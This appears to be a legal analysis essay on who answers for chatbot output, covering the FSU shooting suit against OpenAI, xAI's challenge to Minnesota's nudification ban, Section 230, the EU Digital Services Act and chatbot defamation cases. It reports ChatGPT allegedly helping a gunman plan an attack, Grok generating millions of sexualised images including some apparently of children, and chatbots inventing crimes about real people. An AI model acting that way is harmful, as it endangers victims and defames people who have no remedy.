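OpenAI has raised a First Amendment defence in a suit over a mass shooting that killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. The widow of one victim says that ChatGPT helped the gunman plan the attack. Her complaint alleges that the accused student asked ChatGPT when the student union was busiest, according to PBS's *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*. She also argues that OpenAI should have built a system to alert someone that the police might need to investigate. OpenAI replied in September 2026 that it could not have known what he planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. In October, the widow told the court that OpenAI could not use free speech as a defence, according to Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*.

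Bassini's theory applies to only part of this dispute. People can have innocent reasons to ask about a building's busy hours, and a rule that made companies withhold the answer would affect everyone who asks. A duty to alert someone to a planned attack would take no information away from readers, so the right to receive information doesn't rule it out, though the duty may be a bad idea for other reasons, such as users' privacy.

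Florida's attorney general has separately sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects other plaintiffs to use that complaint as a model and legislators to learn from it which chatbot problems they might regulate.

Elon Musk's company xAI went to court to stop Minnesota's ban on "nudification" from taking effect. The state passed the ban in May 2026, with only one legislator voting against it. Nudification means using AI to turn a photograph of an identifiable person into a realistic nude image. The law applies to websites and software developers that let users do this, with penalties of $500,000 per violation, according to AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison*. The Minnesota Attorney General's Office cites an estimate that xAI's Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in 11 days, about 23,000 of which appeared to show children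 (*Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban*, 2026).

xAI sued days before the law took effect on 1 August, calling it a content-based restriction that reached too much lawful speech. The US Justice Department supported the company, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reported. Minnesota answered with *Moody*. In its *xAI TRO Response*, the attorney general's office argued that a company attacking a whole law before anyone has enforced it must show that the unconstitutional applications outweigh the constitutional ones, and that xAI had not come close.

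On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend Minnesota's AI nudification law because xAI had waited too long and had not shown irreparable harm. He did not decide whether the law violated the First Amendment, according to MLex's *xAI loses bid to block Minnesota's AI nudification law* (2026). On 2 October, a federal appeals court put the law on hold while the suit continues, MPR News reported in *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in xAI lawsuit* (2026). xAI says its image tool has "rigorous protections" against nudified pictures, and it has begun suing users it accuses of evading them.

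Bassini includes images in his definition of AI output, so his theory could bring these pictures within the First Amendment. Minnesota would then have to justify the ban, and the harm to the people depicted is a strong justification. The law's breadth is harder to defend. xAI could look for lawful pictures that the ban also covers, such as a sufficiently realistic nude caricature of a politician.

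### American exceptionalism

Lopes and Bassini expect AI to become the next example of American exceptionalism, the unusually strong protection the United States gives free speech compared with other liberal democracies. American courts interpret speech broadly and rank it above most competing interests, while European courts weigh it against dignity, privacy and reputation without giving it priority.

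This matters for the nudification law, because an American state has to justify having such a law, while a European state might have to justify not having one. In *Söderman v. Sweden* (2013), the European Court of Human Rights found that Sweden had violated a girl's right to respect for her private life, because its law gave her no adequate remedy against her stepfather, who had secretly tried to film her undressed. If someone fed a woman's photograph into a nudification tool, she could make a similar argument.

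American exceptionalism may also work against Bassini. Because American law makes restrictions on covered speech so hard to defend, anyone who wants to regulate AI has a reason to deny that its output is speech. Salib says openly that this worries him. Accepting coverage restricts a European judge less, since the court will still balance the reader's interest against other people's. So although Lopes and Bassini look to the United States for the broadest protection of AI output, European courts may agree more readily that the output is covered.

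Evelyn Mary Aswad, an American law professor, relies on international law instead of the First Amendment. In the introduction that The Volokh Conspiracy published in April 2026, she argues that the global standard on freedom of expression protects people's right to seek and receive information of any kind, including AI output. This standard is Article 19 of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, a United Nations treaty. Article 19 suits the argument better than either of Bassini's texts because it includes the freedom to "seek" information, which Article 10 of the European Convention does not mention. Typing a question into a chatbot is an obvious way to do that.

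Aswad also treats the user as a speaker, which Bassini does not. Someone who shares AI output as part of her own speech exercises the right to impart information, so a government that blocks her post has to justify restricting that right as well. Aswad argues that companies offering general-purpose AI should respect freedom of expression in their own operations. By that standard, the reader in Rotterdam would have a complaint against DeepSeek even though no European government blocked the answer, but could not take it to court because the standards on corporate responsibility are not legally binding on companies. xAI could not win its Minnesota case by relying on the Covenant either, because the United States ratified it in 1992 but declared that its main provisions create no rights that people can enforce directly in American courts.

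## Who should answer for false or harmful output?

Suppose a patient asks a chatbot about her new dentist, and it answers that he was convicted of insurance fraud in 2019. He has never been on trial, and the claim appears on no web page. Bassini's theory does not stop the dentist from suing, because states may forbid defamation even when it is covered speech. In *AI Speech Is Protected but Not Immune from Liability*, Lyons (2026) also argues that the First Amendment does not bar a defamation claim over a demonstrably false and damaging statement about a real person.

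Whether the First Amendment covers chatbot output still affects what the dentist has to prove. The US Supreme Court has held that the First Amendment requires fault in most defamation cases. A public figure must show that the defendant knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk that it was. A private person such as the dentist usually has to show at least negligence. If chatbot output were not speech, a state could make AI companies pay for every false accusation, however careful they had been.

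### Neither host nor publisher

Internet law divides companies into service providers, which carry or store other people's content, and content providers, which produce their own. A social network is usually not liable for a user's post because someone else wrote it and the company may never have read it. A newspaper is responsible for its articles because its editors chose to print them.

A chatbot company fits neither description well. No third party wrote the sentence about the dentist, so the company did more than pass it on, but no editor approved it either. Bassini doubts that producing an answer from training data and a user's query amounts to proper editorial activity. He says that language models, like hosting services, have neither knowledge of nor control over the content they make available. But he concedes that this content is "something more like their own product". Much of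 the argument over liability is about which of these observations should count for more.

### Section 230

In the United States, an AI company might defend itself with Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996, which bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher or speaker of information that someone else provided. Congress was reacting to a 1995 New York ruling against Prodigy, which the court treated as a publisher because it moderated its message boards. Under Section 230, online services no longer faced liability as publishers for moderating, and in 1997 a federal appeals court held that the immunity continues even after a victim has complained.

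The immunity does not extend to content that the company is responsible, "in whole or in part", for creating or developing. In a 2023 article on AI libel, Eugene Volokh argued that Congress never chose to immunise companies whose software creates messages that no third party had expressed. Matt Perault also concluded that Section 230 would not protect ChatGPT. Jess Miers disagreed, arguing that ChatGPT's output consists entirely of third-party information scraped from the web, so the company creates nothing. Her argument is strongest when an answer closely paraphrases a web page, but it is weak in the dentist's case because nobody on the web had accused him of anything.

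Bassini thinks AI companies will most likely count as content providers and so fall outside Section 230. But he discusses a warning from Peter Henderson, Tatsunori Hashimoto and Mark Lemley, who wrote that companies which "put their head in the sand may be immune", while those that intervene to improve matters may lose immunity. A developer whose model merely repeats text from the web can say that the content is other people's, but one that trains its model to rewrite dubious claims has contributed more to the wording, so a court might hold it responsible for the mistakes that remain. That would bring back the problem Congress tried to solve after the Prodigy ruling. Bassini asks whether to expect a version of Section 230 for generative AI, but does not say whether Congress should pass one.

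The best-known American ruling on chatbot defamation did not depend on Section 230. In *Walters v. OpenAI*, a journalist asked ChatGPT about a lawsuit, and it told him that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused in the suit of embezzling money from a gun rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the suit, and the journalist soon found this out and published nothing. In May 2025, a Georgia judge ruled for OpenAI. She reasoned that a reasonable reader in the journalist's position would not have taken the statement as fact, because ChatGPT had warned of possible errors. She also found that Walters had not shown even negligence and had suffered no damage. The dentist would have a better case if his patient believed the answer and went elsewhere, but he would still have to show that the company had been careless.

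Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist, sued Google in Delaware in October 2025. He alleges that its AI models falsely accused him of sexual assault and other crimes, and that they continued to do so after he complained. Google said that most of his claims concerned errors by its Bard chatbot that it had addressed in 2023. His complaints matter because a public figure has to prove that the defendant knew a statement was false or was reckless about its truth. Volokh has argued that an AI company can meet that standard of fault if it learns of a specific falsehood and fails to block it. American defamation law could therefore make AI companies liable for falsehoods they fail to block after being notified, without any new statute.

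### The Digital Services Act

The EU's Digital Services Act of 2022 offers a safe harbour with more conditions. A hosting service is not liable for illegal content stored by a user as long as the service does not know about it. Under the notice-and-action procedure, anyone can report an item, and a sufficiently precise and well-founded notice gives the service that knowledge. The service must then act quickly or lose the safe harbour. The Act does not require services to monitor everything in advance.

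Services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU have extra duties once the European Commission designates them as very large platforms or search engines. They must assess and reduce the systemic risks they create, for instance to elections, public health or children. These duties can cover harmful but lawful content.

In 2023, Beatriz Botero Arcila proposed treating large language models as online search engines under the Act. The Act defines a search engine as an intermediary service that lets users search, in principle, all websites and returns results "in any format". A chatbot also takes a query and returns related information, so on her reading it should not matter that the result is a paragraph rather than a list of links. Bassini describes the consequences as a carrot, the safe harbour, and a stick, the systemic risk duties that the largest AI services would have to meet.

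Philipp Hacker, Andreas Engel and Marco Mauer wanted to extend only selected parts of the Act to generative AI, especially its notice-and-action rules. Users and trusted flaggers (organisations whose reports get priority) would report problematic output, and the company's engineers would then have to modify what the system generates. A notice about the dentist should therefore lead to a change in the system as well as the removal of one answer.

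Bassini finds "no solid basis" for Botero Arcila's reading. Legislators did not have generative AI in mind when they wrote the Act, and a chatbot helps create content, while a search engine only retrieves it. But he thinks some standalone chatbots might be covered because, according to the preamble to the EU's AI Act, AI systems may be provided as intermediary services or as parts of them.

Bassini rejects the reading but thinks its results would be partly desirable. AI output is still often inaccurate, and he fears that making companies directly liable for everything illegal in it would discourage innovation. OpenAI and Google can afford the lawsuits, but a startup may decide not to enter the market.

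By April 2026, Bassini was arguing more firmly for extending these rules. In Verfassungsblog's *Beyond Intermediaries* (2026), he and Andrea Palumbo favour applying the Digital Services Act, or a special regime based on it, to generative AI, including standalone chatbots. They want to fill a gap in the AI Act, which requires developers of certain general-purpose models to manage systemic risks from the models themselves. They argue that duties covering only the model do not adequately address safeguards in a chatbot's user interface, such as displaying a warning, ending the conversation or contacting emergency services when someone writes about suicide.

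### Can a notice correct a chatbot?

If someone had posted the false claim about the dentist on a social network, the network could delete it. A chatbot writes a new answer each time, so there is no post to remove. The next patient who asks may get a correct answer, and a week later the false claim of a fraud conviction may reappear in different words.

Something similar happened to two publishers in the Munich case about Google's AI Overviews. When someone searched for one publisher's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete had suggested, the overview began with "yes" and described dubious business practices. According to the judgment, LG München I (2026), the publishers' lawyers wrote to Google on 2 February, and Google directed them to an online form. They submitted it, but a search on 10 February still produced a similar text, and on 24 February Google asked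 for more information.

Later overviews gave different answers and even included a warning not to confuse the publisher with a dubious company, so Google's system could correct the error. The court still granted an interim injunction, partly because nobody could rule out that the algorithms would display the false claims again.

A company can also respond more crudely, by blocking a person's name. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT broke off whenever it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor. ChatGPT had earlier said that he went to prison for bribery, when he had helped to expose it. Blocking a name prevents new falsehoods about that person, but it also stops ChatGPT from telling readers anything true about him or anyone else with the same name.

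On Bassini's own theory, that is a loss to readers, but a company that risks liability after every notice has a reason to accept it. Readers would lose much less with a filter that checked only sentences linking the dentist to fraud, though it might miss the claim in a new wording. Notice-and-action can work for chatbots if the law requires reasonable steps against a specific false claim, but it cannot guarantee that the claim will never return.

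### Who pays before the notice?

A safe harbour assumes that a company does not know or control what it makes available, which seems hard to reconcile with calling the output speech. Bassini admits that his proposal may look paradoxical if a generative system is engaged in genuine expression or has editorial responsibility for its output. He replies that the system's technical features make proper editorial activity unlikely. His listener-based rationale also helps him, because it doesn't require the company to be expressing anything.

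That answers the charge of contradiction, but his claim that AI companies lack control is weaker. An AI company doesn't know what its chatbot has written because it built a system that answers without anyone checking, whereas a social network doesn't know what a user has written because the user is a separate person. LG München I held that Google must answer for its overviews because only Google can influence the algorithms behind them. The judges added that Google could compare each overview with the web pages it relied on, and they denied Google the safe harbour for hosts.

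The dentist is also worse off than someone defamed on a social network, who can try to sue the person who wrote the post. His patient only asked a question, and no website accused him. LG München I recognised this gap when it refused to limit Google's duty to obvious violations, because victims of less obvious ones would then have no adequate remedy. It left open whether Google had to check an overview before anyone complained, since the publishers had already complained.

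Under notice-and-action, the dentist could still ask a court to stop the company from repeating the claim, because the Digital Services Act leaves courts free to order this. But he would probably lose compensation for the patients who left before he complained. He might not learn of the claim for months, since chatbot conversations are usually private. Bassini does not say who should bear that loss. A safe harbour could depend on reasonable precautions, such as checking criminal accusations against named people before displaying them. A company that failed to take such precautions would then have to pay for the early harm, but a startup that took them would stay protected.

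The dentist may also have a claim under data protection law, which requires companies to keep personal data accurate and lets people seek compensation for violations. The Munich publishers could not use this law because they are companies. In 2025, the campaign group noyb filed a complaint in Norway after ChatGPT falsely told a man that he had murdered two of his children. That December, the EU's Court of Justice held that an online marketplace could not use the hosting safe harbour to avoid its data protection duties in a case about an advertisement that falsely presented a woman as offering sexual services. A safe harbour for chatbots might therefore protect companies less than Bassini hopes.

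Other German courts have also been willing to hold AI companies responsible. In September 2025, a Hamburg court ordered xAI to stop its chatbot Grok from falsely claiming that the campaign group Campact was funded with taxpayers' money, according to heise online's *LG Hamburg*. Vetrugno (2026), in *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks*, describes rulings from Frankfurt and Hamm that also support holding companies responsible, in these cases under competition law. The Hamm court allowed an appeal to the Federal Court of Justice, and Google has said it will appeal against the Munich ruling, according to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026).

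The Munich judges accepted that Google could in principle invoke freedom of expression, but they gave that freedom little weight because the opinions in the overview came from an algorithm and did not express anyone's conviction. They focused on Google's interests as the speaker and did not separately consider what readers would lose. Bassini's approach would also have weighed readers' interests, but this would probably not have changed the result, since readers gain very little from a false accusation of fraud.

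### False but lawful

Notice-and-action applies only to illegal content. If a chatbot tells voters that a candidate's housing plan would double their rents, the claim may be misleading without breaking any law, and the company would not have to remove it after receiving a notice. The remaining tool is the systemic risk duties, which Bassini thinks could help significantly in fighting disinformation.

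But these duties give a public authority influence over what people may read, the danger Bassini's theory is meant to guard against. The Commission can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover for violating the Act, so a cautious company might withhold lawful answers about elections altogether. Bassini's theory could limit this by requiring the Commission to justify the loss to readers if it told a company to stop its chatbot from answering questions about the housing plan. The Commission could much more easily justify requiring the chatbot to link to its sources.

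### ChatGPT becomes a search engine

On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT as a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act. *Commission Designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox Under Digital Services Act* calls it a "hybrid service" because it answers prompts and can also search the web. Hajdari (2026) reports in *EU places ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox under strictest digital safety rules* that ChatGPT's search function had about 159 million monthly users in the EU. OpenAI has to comply with the extra duties that come with the designation by January 2027.

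The Commission adopted a classification that Bassini had found legally doubtful. In Il Sole 24 Ore's *The Digital Services Act faces a (crucial) test from ChatGPT*, he welcomes the chance to require safeguards in the application itself but still questions whether generating content fits the neutral role of an intermediary. He also asks whether the designation covers the whole service or only its search features.

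The difference could matter a great deal during an election. According to The Next Web's *The EU has regulated ChatGPT as a search engine*, a request for a list of local candidates should fall under the Act, but a conversation about whom to vote for may not. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026) suggest in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* that the chat function could count as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI would also have to assess.

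The designation clearly imposes heavier duties on OpenAI, but it is less clear that it also limits OpenAI's liability. The Act does not say which of its safe harbours, if any, applies to search engines. The Next Web argues that designating ChatGPT as a platform would have implied that OpenAI only hosts other people's content. If other courts follow the Munich ruling, OpenAI could have to manage systemic risks and also answer directly for false statements about people like the dentist. Bassini wanted companies to get lighter liability in return for the heavier duties.

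### The new product liability rules

New EU product liability rules apply to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software, including AI systems, as a product, so a person harmed by a defect can claim compensation without proving that the manufacturer was at fault. The rules cover death, physical injury and medically recognised psychological harm, along with some damage to property and data. They don't cover harm to reputation, so they would not help the dentist recover his lost income.

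The rules could help a family whose child was harmed after long conversations with a chatbot, as Megan Garcia alleged in her Florida suit. But their preamble states that information is not a product. In 2021, under the previous rules, the EU's Court of Justice held that a wrong health tip did not make a printed newspaper a defective product. The paper had told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for hours instead of minutes. An AI company could argue that its chatbot's bad advice is also information. An injured user would reply that the chatbot is software, and that a system which keeps producing dangerous advice is defective.
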